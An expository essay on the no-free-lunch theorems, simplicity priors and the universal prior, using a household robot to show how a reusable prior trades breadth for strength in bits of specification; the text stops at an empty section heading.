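# How Broad a Reusable Prior Can Be: No-Free-Lunch Limits and the Trade-off Between Breadth and Strength

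## Reusable priors, per-task specification and the no-free-lunch theorem

A reusable prior is a set of assumptions that a designer builds into an agent once and then relies on for many tasks. The assumptions can be part of a robot's body, its sensors, its learning method, or a model of what people like and dislike. Alternatively, people can specify what they want for each task. Most working systems do some of each, and the designer has to decide how much to build in.

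Suppose a household robot will load the dishwasher, fold laundry and carry drinks to guests, and its owner does not want it to break things. The owner can add a penalty for breakage to the instructions for every chore, such as one for chipped plates when it loads the dishwasher and another for dropped glasses when it carries drinks. Or the manufacturer can fit soft fingers and cap the grip force once, and the owner never has to mention breakage again. This design saves work on every chore that involves fragile things, but it gets in the way when the robot has to open a stuck jar or scrub a burnt pan. The no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results from the 1990s, express this kind of trade-off mathematically. People often credit them with more than they prove, so the proofs are worth going through.

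### Terms, and a unit for specification

A *task* is one job for an agent, here usually an environment together with a *reward function*. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to what the agent does or brings about, and designers train the agent to maximise that number. *Per-task specification is* the information people must supply for one task, whether as reward code, examples, corrections or comparisons between outcomes. A *prior* is a weighting of possible tasks or solutions that the designer fixes before having any information about the present task. *Inductive bias* is a broader term for anything in a learner that makes it prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data, and a prior is one way to express it.

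The *task distribution* is how often each possible task comes up. A prior's *breadth* is the share of possible tasks on which it helps. Breadth doesn't depend on how often those tasks come up, so a prior with very little breadth can still help every day. A prior's *strength* is the amount of specification it removes on a task it fits. *Mismatch* occurs when a task comes up that the prior rules out or makes too improbable. A *hard prior* gives some tasks zero weight, while a *soft prior* gives every task some weight. The *design cost* of a reusable prior is the one-time work of building it, and the *break-even number* is the number of tasks after which the savings exceed that cost. A *generalist* is a design meant for many tasks, and a *specialist* is one made for a single task.

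The bit is the natural unit for a prior's strength. If the owner has in mind one of N equally likely specifications, identifying it takes log₂ N bits, because k yes/no answers can distinguish at most 2ᵏ specifications. For example, if the owner wants one of 1,024 acceptable-looking ways to load the dishwasher, identifying it takes at least ten answers. A yes/no answer supplies at most one bit on average, and it supplies less when one answer was more likely than the other. Asking whether plates go in the dishwasher at all yields almost no information, because the answer is almost certainly yes.

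When specifications are not equally likely, one with prior probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. Suppose the manufacturer builds in a hard prior that spreads its weight evenly over 64 of the 1,024 loadings. An owner who wants one of those 64 now supplies six bits instead of ten, so the prior has a strength of four bits. An owner who wants one of the other 960 cannot get it, because no series of answers will lead the robot to a loading with zero weight. A soft prior might instead put 15/16 of its weight on the favoured 64 and spread the rest evenly over the other 960. It saves about 3.9 bits on each favoured loading and adds about 3.9 bits on each of the others. Because probabilities sum to one, a prior that raises some specifications above their equal share must lower others below it.

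### The proof by counting

The bits above measure how much information the owner must supply if the robot can only wait for answers. A learning robot is supposed to need less, because it generalises from a few answers to cases nobody has mentioned. The no-free-lunch theorem for supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) is about this kind of generalisation, and a very small example is enough to explain it.

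Suppose the robot must learn whether a steel mug, a wine glass and a porcelain cup go in the dishwasher. Each item is labelled yes or no, so there are 2³ = 8 possible worlds. The owner says yes to the mug and the glass. Two worlds fit those answers, one in which the cup also goes in and one in which it does not. Whatever the robot guesses about the cup, it is right in one of these worlds and wrong in the other.

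Other answers from the owner give the same result. The table uses one learning rule, which predicts the shared label when the two known labels agree and predicts yes when they differ.

| Steel mug | Wine glass | The rule's guess for the porcelain cup | If the true label is yes | If the true label is no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| yes | no | yes | right | wrong |
| no | yes | yes | right | wrong |
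| no | no | no | wrong | right |

The rule is right in four of the eight worlds, and a rule that always guesses the opposite is right in the other four. A rule that ignores the owner and always guesses yes is also right in four worlds, though a different four. Every rule scores four, because in each row the guess is right in exactly one world.

Prediction rules have the same distribution of errors across all possible histories, as well as the same average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine someone predicting on three successive mornings whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty, from the previous mornings alone. There are eight possible histories and 2⁷ = 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in three, and three errors in one, so the rules differ only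 in which histories they do well on.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the count for any finite case. With n possible inputs, k possible labels and m inputs already seen, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data. For each unseen input and each label, kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of these functions assign that label to that input. Each label therefore has a 1/k share of the remaining functions, the same share it had before the learner saw any data.

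Their example uses 19 inputs and 19 labels. The learner sees that 4 maps to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to predict the label for 0. About 288 quintillion functions fit these data, and for each of the 19 possible labels, about 15 quintillion of them map 0 to that label. Almost everyone would guess f(x) = x and answer 0. But f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with arithmetic modulo 19, also fits the three points and gives 9.

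Statistical theory favours small families of functions because they leave less room for fitting accidents in the data, but it does not determine which small family to choose. The straight line belongs to a family of 361 lines in this setting, and Ebtekar and colleagues construct a family of cubics, also with 361 members, that contains the strange function. Family size therefore gives no reason to prefer the straight line. Appeals to simplicity run into a similar difficulty, because a function's simplicity usually means the length of its shortest description, and that length depends on the language of description. For any prior, there is a code that gives short descriptions to whatever the prior favours.

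Tom Mitchell drew the practical lesson in his 1980 technical report *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*: to generalize beyond its examples, a program needs some ground for choosing between rules other than their consistency with the data. He called any such ground a "bias". Without one, a program keeps every classification rule that is consistent with its examples and prefers none of them. These rules all agree on items the program has seen, but half of them classify a new item as positive and half as negative, so the program can only look up its own examples. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite Mitchell first among the sources for what they call the central insight in machine learning.

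Letting the robot learn its bias from earlier tasks, which is called meta-learning, doesn't spare the designer the choice, because the same counting argument applies. Ebtekar and colleagues treat each completed task as a single data point in a larger learning problem. Even if the robot has learned every past task perfectly, the functions that the next task might involve remain evenly divided. Their illustration is a toy version of evolution. An infinite population of creatures, each born with a random function from 19 inputs to 19 outputs, faces one input a day, and only those whose output equals the input survive. After three days, every survivor handles the three inputs it has met, but when a new input arrives on the fourth day, only one in nineteen survives, the same fraction as on the first. The survivors do generalise if the initial population leans towards functions that simple circuits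 can compute, but that lean has to be there from the start. A record of past tasks can therefore support a reusable prior only together with the assumption that future tasks resemble past ones, which is usually sensible but which the designer still has to make.

### The general theorem

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a much more general version of the result that allows for randomized learners and noisy data. He scored learners only on inputs outside the training set, since otherwise a learner could score well by memorizing the training data. The probability of each level of this off-training-set error, summed over all possible target functions, is the same for every learning algorithm.

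The theorem requires a measure of error for which the total penalty for a guess, added up over all possible true answers, is the same for every guess. Counting one point for each wrong label meets this condition, but squared error on a numerical scale does not. A guess in the middle of the scale is on average closer to the true answer than a guess at either end, so a learner that always guesses near the middle has a small advantage that does not come from learning.

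Wolpert's best-known illustration compares cross-validation with anti-cross-validation. Cross-validation, the standard way to choose between two learning methods, holds back part of the data and picks the method that predicts it better, while anti-cross-validation picks the one that predicts it worse. Averaged uniformly over targets, the two perform equally well. *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (Wolpert, 2021) works through a case where the target labels everything yes or everything no, and the two candidate methods predict the most common and least common labels seen so far. Anti-cross-validation then picks the wrong method every time and gets every new item wrong. By the theorem, there must be other targets on which it beats coin-tossing by enough to make up the loss.

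### The version for search

Much of what a robot does is search rather than classification. It tries a grip, sees how well it holds, and tries another. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a matching theorem for search. A search algorithm, in their sense, is any rule for choosing a new point to try based on the points tried so far and their values. Performance can be any function of the sequence of values found, such as the best value after 50 tries. Every search algorithm has the same average performance over all possible assignments of values to points.

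The reason is the same as in the porcelain cup example. If all assignments count equally, the value at an untried point is equally likely to be any of the possible values, whatever the earlier points showed, so it makes no difference which point the algorithm tries next. Hill climbing, which moves towards better values, would therefore find maxima no faster on average than hill descending or picking points at random. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives the average search time as (number of points + 1) / (number of good points + 1). With 999 possible grips, any search order needs 500 tries on average if one grip works and 100 if nine do.

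Wolpert and Macready count only distinct points and ignore computing time, so the no-free-lunch theorem has no bearing on whether one algorithm runs faster than another. The theorem also doesn't cover algorithms that revisit points, as *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows formally, so it is consistent with the fact that a robot that keeps retrying grips it has already tested is worse than one that remembers them.

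Wolpert and Macready also describe what it means for a prior to match the problems an algorithm faces. They use two lists that cover all possible problems. The first gives the probability of facing each problem, and the second gives the probability that a given algorithm produces the desired result on it. The algorithm's overall performance is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. If the first list is uniform, every algorithm gets the same sum. Otherwise, performance depends on whether the algorithm does well on the more probable problems.

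### When exactly the search theorem holds

Nobody faces all possible problems, so it matters which smaller collections also produce a tie. In 2001, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed that when every problem in a collection is equally likely, all non-repeating search algorithms perform equally well on average if and only if the collection is *closed under permutation*. This means that shuffling which input gets which value in any of its problems always yields a problem in the collection.

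Suppose the robot is looking for the coffee, which is in one of four cupboards. If it could be in any of the four, the collection contains four problems and is closed, because shuffling the cupboards only turns one of these problems into another. Every search order then takes 2.5 openings on average. If the coffee is only ever in one of the two cupboards beside the kettle, the collection contains two problems and is not closed, because a shuffle can move the coffee to one of the other two cupboards. A robot that opens the two likely cupboards first needs 1.5 openings on average, and one that opens them last needs 3.5.

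Closed collections are rare. Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, worked out how rare, and the dishwasher example shows how the argument goes. Sort its eight worlds by how many of the three vessels get a yes. That gives four groups, of one, three, three and one. Shuffling the vessels moves a world around within its group and never out of it, so a closed collection has to contain each group entire or not at all. Four groups allow 2⁴ − 1 = 15 non-empty closed collections, out of 2⁸ − 1 = 255 collections altogether, or about 6%. In general, with |X| inputs and |Y| values, the number of groups is the binomial coefficient C(|X| + |Y| − 1, |X|). Two raised to that number, minus one, gives the count of closed collections, out of 2^(|Y|^|X|) − 1 in all. With eight inputs and yes/no values the share is already down to about 4 × 10⁻⁷⁵. (The paper prints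 a far smaller figure, 10⁻¹⁷⁰, for this case, which does not follow from its own formula.)

This is weaker evidence against the theorem's relevance than it looks, because it treats every collection of problems as equally likely. Critics object to the same kind of uniform count in the theorem itself, and a household's chores are not drawn at random from all conceivable collections of chores. Igel and Toussaint recognise this weakness and add a better argument. In most practical problems, some inputs are neighbours, and values do not jump from one extreme to the other between them. Moving a grip one millimetre to the left, for example, does not usually turn the best hold into the worst. Any collection that obeys such a limit on steepness is not closed, since some shuffle would put the best and worst grips side by side. A limit on the number of separate local optima has the same effect, if it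 is below the largest number possible.

They also extended the condition to problems that are not equally likely. The tie then holds if and only if any two problems that are shuffles of each other have the same probability. A household where the coffee is somewhat more often beside the kettle than above the fridge violates this condition.

When the no-free-lunch condition fails, some algorithms differ on some measure of performance, but these results don't establish how large the difference is. It could be minute, and Igel and Toussaint speak of a "Free Appetizer" rather than a free lunch. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) studies a case small enough to enumerate, the 2²⁴ yes/no functions on the 24 orderings of four items, and finds groups of algorithms with unequal efficiency on restricted subsets of those functions. This confirms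 that the gaps exist, though in a setting far removed from practical tasks.

### What the theorems do not establish

People often use the name "no free lunch" for three different claims. The first is that all learners have the same average performance when all targets are weighted equally, and the second is that every learner fails on some task. Both are theorems. The third, which people usually want to make when they argue about a design, is that a particular bias hurts performance on the tasks that actually come up. This claim is empirical, and its truth can vary from one robot to another.

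The tie between learners depends on the uniform average, which critics have disputed. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that weighting all targets equally in effect assumes that learning is impossible, because the next example is still fifty-fifty however many one has seen. Under that assumption, it is unsurprising that all learners perform equally well. The forum post *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* makes the same complaint more bluntly. It describes the target as a function generated by rolling a die for every input, and concludes that the theorem has almost no bearing on planning or invention in the real world.

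Wolpert replies that the uniform average is a device for comparing learners, not a claim that the world is uniform. Averaging over priors instead of targets gives the same tie, since, loosely speaking, learner A beats learner B under as many priors as B beats A. Pointing out that the real world is not uniform therefore does not support any particular learner. Sterkenburg and Grünwald respond that this average weights all priors equally, so their objection applies here too, and that Wolpert has to justify the weighting. They seem right that nobody has to accept a uniform weighting, whether over targets or over priors. But Wolpert's narrower point still holds, that a designer who says only that "the world has structure" has not yet given a reason to prefer one prior over another.

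Every learner fails on some task, and proving this requires no assumption about how likely the targets are. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report a version from Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook, which concerns a learner that sees at most half of the possible inputs. For any such learner, there is a task on which its expected error is at least a quarter, while another learner makes no errors. The proof can use a uniform average over all labellings as an intermediate step. On average, the learner gets half of the unseen inputs wrong, which is at least a quarter of all inputs, and at least one labelling must be as bad as the average. The other learner always answers with that labelling.

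Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, gives stronger results of this kind for learners that predict an endless sequence of zeros and ones. A learner succeeds on a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Any method then succeeds on a countable set of sequences and fails on an uncountable one. But Belot also shows that one method can succeed wherever another does and in further cases, so although every learner fails somewhere, it does not follow that all learners, or all priors, are equally good.

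The theorems also do not undermine the guarantees that learning theory offers for standard methods, although those guarantees are conditional. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that many algorithms take two inputs, the data and a *model*, which is a set of candidate hypotheses that somebody chooses for the application. The theory guarantees good performance relative to the best hypothesis in that model, and in this sense cross-validation is preferable to anti-cross-validation. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about methods that use a set of weights over hypotheses instead of a single fixed set. The bias remains, but it lies in the model or weights that a person supplies rather than in the algorithm. For the household robot, that person can be the manufacturer, who supplies them once, or the owner, who supplies them for every chore.

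Whether a given bias hurts in practice depends on how common each world is, as the rule in the table above shows. It was right in four of the eight worlds. Suppose that in nine households out of ten all three vessels get the same label, with all-yes and all-no equally common, and that the remaining tenth is spread evenly over the other six worlds. The rule is then right about the porcelain cup 93% of the time. Suppose instead that in nine households out of ten the porcelain cup is the odd one out, with the remainder again spread evenly. The same rule is then right only 7% of the time, and it would be better to build in the opposite rule. Both sets of weights are compatible with every theorem in this section, so choosing between them takes evidence about households.

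## Checking whether the tasks share structure a prior can use

A manufacturer could collect evidence about households one kitchen at a time or, more ambitiously, look for structure that almost all real tasks share, so that one prior could serve for all of them. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argue that this shared structure is simplicity. In their view, almost all real datasets belong to the tiny minority of possible datasets that a short program could produce, and neural networks favour the same minority. If they are right, most of the tasks that the no-free-lunch theorem averages over rarely arise in practice.

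### Compressible data and learnable data

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it in a fixed programming language. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a one-line loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ programs of at most n − k bits, so at most one string in 2ᵏ⁻¹ has a program at least k bits shorter than itself. For k = 10, that is one in 512. Weighting all datasets equally therefore amounts to assuming that the data are incompressible.

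Ordinary datasets compress far more than uniformly random data would. Goldblum and colleagues used a standard file compressor to reduce a collection of Amazon product reviews to 393 MB and a collection of speech recordings to 8.36 GB, including the decompression program. If all text datasets of the reviews' original size were equally likely, the probability of compressing the reviews this much would be below 10 to the power of minus 1.29 billion. After shuffling, the same data compressed only to 837 MB and 9.69 GB, so much of the saving came from the order of the data rather than from a wasteful file format.

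A robot mostly has to learn labels, such as which items go in the dishwasher, so it matters more whether the labels are compressible once the items are known. Any classifier that outputs probabilities can also be used to compress labels. Writing out 10,000 yes/no labels directly takes 10,000 bits. If a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 90% every time, each label needs only log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.15 bits, and the full list about 1,520. Recovering the labels also requires the classifier, so this saves space only if the classifier takes less than about 8,480 bits to describe.

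Goldblum and colleagues reverse this argument to prove their own no-free-lunch theorem. Random labels almost certainly have no short description, so no classifier of bounded size can fit a large enough set of them appreciably better than guessing. A compact classifier that fits a large dataset well is therefore strong evidence that the labels were not random. They found such classifiers for most of the tabular datasets they tested and for two standard collections of labelled photographs.

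A short description also limits overfitting. If a rule takes K bits to describe, in a language fixed before the data arrive, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true error exceeds its error on n training examples by at most √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)). For a 500-bit rule fitted to 20,000 examples, the error rate on new examples is, with 99% confidence, at most 9.4 percentage points higher than on the training examples. This assumes that the new examples come from the same source as the training examples, which may not hold when a robot moves to another home.

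### Networks outside their own domain

Convolutional networks are designed for images, on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, wrote each column into a pixel, and trained small convolutional networks on the resulting pictures, which have no meaningful spatial layout. The networks still predicted well. A bound of the kind above, computed from the compressed size of each trained network, came close to the actual test error, so simplicity alone accounts for most of the success.

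In this case, a prior designed for vision helped on tabular tasks. But the comparison was with random labels and random guessing, not with methods designed for tables, so we don't know how much the mismatch reduced accuracy.

The researchers next looked for the same preference in language models. To test GPT-3, a family of these models, they generated number sequences from short formulas that use addition, multiplication, integer division, the number 2 and the position i. For instance, the formula (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest code for a formula that generates it. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as its complexity rose. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, assigned simple sequences more probability than much smaller versions did.

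GPT-3 could have learned this from its training text, so they also tested GPT-2 models with random, untrained parameters. They drew 100,000 binary strings of length 100 from each source and measured each string's complexity as the length of the shortest block that yields the string when repeated. The average complexities were as follows.

| Source of the strings | Base model | Medium model | Large model |
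|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, untrained | 98.00 | 97.99 | 98.00 |
| GPT-2, trained | 60.81 | 48.41 | 46.34 |

Uniformly random strings averaged 98.36, less than 0.4 away from the untrained models on a scale of 100. With so many samples, the difference is statistically beyond doubt, but almost all of the simplicity in the trained models came from training. The average understates what the untrained architecture contributes, because a small drop can hide a large increase in the probability of simple strings. A source that printed a constant string 0.4% of the time and random strings otherwise would lower the average by about the same amount, whereas coin tosses produce a constant string with a probability of only 2 in 2¹⁰⁰. In a separate test on ten-symbol strings, untrained models produced simple strings exponentially more often than complex ones.

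Goldblum and colleagues call several of these experiments proofs of concept and accept that nobody can prove mathematically what real-world datasets are like. The evidence is strong for text, photographs and tables, so I would add no further caveat for them.

 Nobody has run comparable tests on household chores.

### A prior over everything computable

The *universal prior*, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, takes the preference for simplicity to its limit. It halves a program's weight with each extra bit of length, so a task whose shortest program has K bits gets a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ and takes about K bits to identify. Every computable task gets some weight, so this soft prior has the widest possible coverage. But by the count above, it shortens the specification of only a small share of tasks.

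No program can compute the universal prior exactly. Finding the shortest program for a task requires knowing which shorter programs would eventually print it and which would run forever, and no general procedure can tell these apart. Every computable substitute predicts badly on some data. Ebtekar and colleagues note that for every computable predictor there is another that runs about as fast, confidently predicts the opposite, and on some data beats it by an unlimited margin.

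The universal prior also depends on the *reference machine*, the computer or language in which the programs run. A translator between two languages has a fixed length, and by the *invariance theorem*, changing the language changes a task's complexity by at most that length. A translator of 100,000 bits hardly matters for gigabytes of speech, but for a chore that the owner could specify in 200 bits, the choice of language can affect the complexity far more than the chore's content does.

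### How a bad machine ruins an agent

A predictor recovers from a badly chosen machine after a bounded number of extra mistakes, but an agent that chooses its own actions may never recover. The standard example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. It puts a universal prior over all computable environments and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that some choices of machine make AIXI perform almost as badly as any agent can.

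Their construction works for any computable routine. Imagine a robot that washes one fork a day and earns an average reward of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its prior puts a weight of 1/2 on a "hell" environment, which gives zero reward forever once the robot does anything else, and 1/200 on an ordinary universal prior. While the robot washes its fork, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so the odds stay at 100 to 1 in favour of hell. Any other action therefore has an expected reward of at most 1/101, or about 0.0099, even if it would earn the maximum reward in the ordinary case. Washing the fork earns 0.05, so the robot keeps doing it.

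The same construction can lock AIXI into a policy that predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin. A commenter in the forum thread *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid* describes a version of AIXI that keeps printing "I am stupid".

The change to the prior leaves every environment with at least 1/200 of its former weight, so identifying an environment takes fewer than eight extra bits. For a passive predictor, those extra bits are the only harm. The robot, however, never gets the observations that would make up for them, because it would have to put down the fork to get them.

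Extra exploration helps, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions one way to add it, Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current weights and acts as if it were true. But Leike and Hutter point out that one exploring agent with a guarantee for all computable environments must take actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. A commenter in the forum thread objects that an agent that tries everything will eventually destroy itself.

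Starting from a sensible machine would be better, but nobody has found a principled way to pick one. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, which failed because the required distribution doesn't exist. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because the standard machine must still be chosen. Some commenters in the thread expect that an ordinary programming language such as C++ would avoid the problem, though they have no proof. They may well be right, since the bad priors are so contrived. Even so, giving every task some weight does not by itself make a prior safe for an agent that acts on it.

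### Simple relative to what?

Ebtekar and colleagues, writing in September 2026, raise the language problem against Goldblum and colleagues. They ask what the data are simple relative to, and why anyone should expect that simplicity to continue. Past success can't justify the expectation, because the no-free-lunch count also applies to sequences of tasks. They propose replacing simplicity with *accessibility*. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with an internet connection can download it with a short command, and someone who knows the play by heart needs only the words "Text of Hamlet". Accessibility depends on what one already has, which they call an *information vantage point*.

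They then define a universal prior over programs that can look things up from that vantage point. Their main theorem shows that any rival predictor's advantage over this prior, in bits, is at most the information about the data that the rival's code contains and the vantage point lacks, plus a constant that depends on the machine. For example, if a rival robot predicts an owner's wishes better because someone programmed in the owner's private list of forbidden dishes, its advantage is limited by how informative that list is, and no small program can create that information from nothing.

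From this they conclude that explaining why general-purpose AI generalises requires universal induction, meaning prediction from a prior over all programs. That is stronger than what they prove. The theorem guarantees that no realistic rival does much better, but all predictors could still do badly, and it assumes unlimited computing time. They also cite several other constructions that match or beat every computable predictor, so the argument doesn't single out one prior. It is still unknown whether trained networks approximate any of these constructions, and the evidence they offer is only preliminary.

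Their objection to Goldblum and colleagues is philosophically sound, but it matters little to a manufacturer, because anyone who sells the same robot two years in a row already assumes that next year's kitchens will resemble this year's. The theorem is more useful for separating what a designer can build in from what the owner has to supply. The manufacturer can draw on manuals, physics and pictures of crockery in advance, but not on the owner's feelings about a particular cup.

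### The case for specialisation

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) use the no-free-lunch theorem to argue for nearly the opposite conclusion. They call human generality an illusion, because people are good at what evolution selected for and don't notice how much lies outside it. Even Magnus Carlsen, they argue, is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't hard to write a program that beats him. They want the field to aim for *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a system that can learn to outperform people at anything they do and can also learn useful tasks they can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns something new.

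Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk objected that the brain is general in the same way a computer is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues replied that with finite time and memory, people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. These positions are compatible because only the second assumes limited resources. A designer can't use either one to determine how many useful tasks one system can cover.

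The paper's argument from the theorem is weaker than its rhetoric suggests. All learners, including specialists, perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. A protein-folding system has an advantage over a generalist only when protein problems are more likely to come up than arbitrary ones. By the same reasoning, a generalist has an advantage when the tasks that come up share structure.

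Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that, because energy is finite, a system that spreads its effort over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. This assumes that effort spent on one task doesn't help with the others. A robot might have 100 units of training effort to spend on 20 chores. If the chores have nothing in common, an equal split gives each one five units. If every chore uses the same grasping skill, the robot can put 60 units into that skill and divide the other 40 equally, so each chore benefits from 62. A specialist that put all 100 units into one chore would still have an advantage on that chore, but a much smaller one than if the chores had nothing in common.

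Goldfeder and colleagues' empirical arguments are better. Training on several tasks at once can make performance worse when the tasks compete for the same parameters, a problem called *negative transfer*. AlphaFold, which was designed specifically to predict protein structures, made dramatic gains in accuracy. Goldfeder and colleagues infer that a system asked to fold both proteins and laundry will probably not match a protein specialist, unless it develops specialised parts internally. That is a large exception, because it lets a single system with specialised components count as a success for specialisation. They also accept that joint training can help when tasks share structure, and they recommend learning generic knowledge from unlabelled data. Most of their remaining disagreement with Goldblum and colleagues is about how much structure tasks share. On that question, Goldblum and colleagues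 can point to transformers, which have taken over many jobs that once had their own specialised methods.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues more formally that "general learning" has no meaning until someone specifies a task distribution. The proofs rely on simple facts. An agent that does well on one task and badly on another passes a test made up entirely of the first and fails a test made up entirely of the second. Similarly, an agent's lowest average score over all possible distributions is its score on its worst task. A robot that can do 99 chores but fails at the hundredth is therefore not general in the distribution-free sense, even though most owners would find it very useful.

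Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small shift in the distribution can destroy generality. The theorem doesn't support this, because its proof requires a shift larger than the failure rate the definition allows. If a robot fails on 1% of chores and the definition allows 5%, at least four percentage points of the distribution have to move before the robot no longer meets the definition.

Anyone proposing a reusable prior should still state which tasks they have in mind, or at least how they weight them. This doesn't imply that the range of tasks must be narrow, and neither do the no-free-lunch theorems.

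### Methods that take the bias as an input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that because many learning methods take a model as an input, a method can be general without one bias having to suit every task. They connect this with the philosopher Elliott Sober's point about David Hume's problem of induction. Every inference from past to future needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one. For example, a robot learning how hard to grip can assume that similar forces have similar effects, but it needs a different assumption to learn which cups its owner is sentimental about.

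If the model contains m candidate rules and the learner picks the one with the fewest errors on n examples, the chosen rule's expected error is at most √(ln m / 2n) above that of the best candidate. With 1,000 rules and 5,000 examples, the gap is at most 2.6 percentage points. The best candidate may still have a high error if the model doesn't suit the task.

Choosing a model can take little information: identifying one of 100 million equally likely models takes only 27 bits. Goldblum and colleagues consider using 20,000 held-out examples to choose among that many models. By their formula, the chosen model's true error is, with 99% confidence, at most about 2.4 percentage points above its measured error. (The paper gives 3.4, which is the figure for 10,000 examples.) Getting the labelled examples is harder, because a household won't supply 20,000 of them for each chore.

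They also tested this idea on a small scale by combining two image classifiers, GoogLeNet, which does well on small datasets, and the larger ViT, which does well on large ones. A single adjustable number set the balance between them, with a penalty for relying on ViT. On the small dataset CIFAR-10, the combination scored 93.9%, against 93.8% for GoogLeNet and 72.0% for ViT. On the large dataset ImageNet, it scored 81.1%, matching ViT, against 69.8% for GoogLeNet. But on CIFAR-100 it scored 72.0%, about three points below GoogLeNet alone. The researchers used the same design each time but fitted the balance separately for each dataset, so some of the bias still came from the task.

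Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that under their reply each model still needs its own justification, and that in deep learning it is hard to say where the method ends and the model begins. Their reply still lets a manufacturer build a general learning method and a menu of models for the owner to choose from, instead of fixing one bias for all chores. Choosing among 16 equally likely models takes four bits of information per chore. The menu is itself a prior, and it is a hard one if it has no entry for unexpected chores.

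Either design helps only if the chores have something in common, and simplicity doesn't guarantee that. "Every cup goes in the dishwasher" and "no cup goes in the dishwasher" are about equally simple, and a hundred simple chores may be unrelated. (With human preferences, the simplest account of someone's behaviour also may not be the right account of what they want.) A more direct test compares the length of a joint description with the total length of separate ones. If 100 chores take 500 bits each, separate descriptions need 50,000 bits. If a shared 5,000-bit description of kitchens, crockery and breakage cuts each chore to 200 bits, the total falls to 25,000.

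The designer should write the shared description using some of the chores and test it on others, because it could shorten the descriptions of the chores it was written from just by storing their details. If it also shortens the descriptions of the new chores, that is good evidence of shared structure. Failure to do so is weaker evidence against shared structure, since no general method can prove that a shorter description doesn't exist.

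## Calculating how much strength each gain in breadth costs

Even if the chores share structure, the manufacturer has to decide how widely to spread the robot's prior. The owner has to add more as the prior's description of kitchens gets looser, from very little when it fits one style of household to nearly everything when it fits every household. We can calculate how much strength the prior loses for each gain in breadth because probabilities sum to one.

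### One bit for every doubling

Suppose a chore has N = 2²⁰ (about a million) possible specifications. Without a prior that favours some of them, the owner supplies 20 bits to pick one. With a hard prior that spreads its weight evenly over s specifications, the owner supplies only log₂ s bits to pick any one of those s, which saves log₂(N/s) bits.

| Specifications covered (s) | Share of all specifications | Bits saved on each | Bits the owner still supplies |
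|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁴ = 16 | 1/65,536 | 16 | 4 |
| 2⁸ = 256 | 1/4,096 | 12 | 8 |
| 2¹⁴ = 16,384 | 1/64 | 6 | 14 |
| 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 | all | 0 | 20 |

Each doubling of breadth reduces strength by one bit, so every chore that the narrower prior already fitted needs one more yes/no answer. The number of specifications gained for that bit varies widely. Going from 16 specifications to 32 adds only 16, while going from half of the million to all of it adds 524,288. Similarly, the prior in the third row rules out more than 98% of the specifications but saves only six bits.

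An uneven prior can't beat this rate. To save b bits on a specification, a prior must give it a weight of at least 2ᵇ/N, and at most N/2ᵇ specifications can have that much weight because the weights sum to at most one. Any prior therefore saves b bits on at most a fraction 2⁻ᵇ of specifications. The limit on how many strings can be compressed has the same form, and *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* connects the two by noting that at most two outcomes can have a probability of 1/2 or more, just as at most two can have a one-bit description.

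This limit applies to codes that someone fixes before seeing the data. As the tutorial points out, anyone who has already seen the string can design a code that writes it as a single "1". A manufacturer does much the same when it tunes the robot to a chore the owner has already described. The bits that describe the chore are still part of the owner's specification, even though they are now stored in the factory settings.

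Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the table's last row with Jorge Luis Borges's story about a library that holds every possible 410-page book. The library is useless as a source of information, because directions to any one book would be as complex as its text. If the librarians put *Hamlet* on an altar, short directions are enough to find it, but only because most other books stay on unremarkable shelves.

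### The average saving and its ceiling

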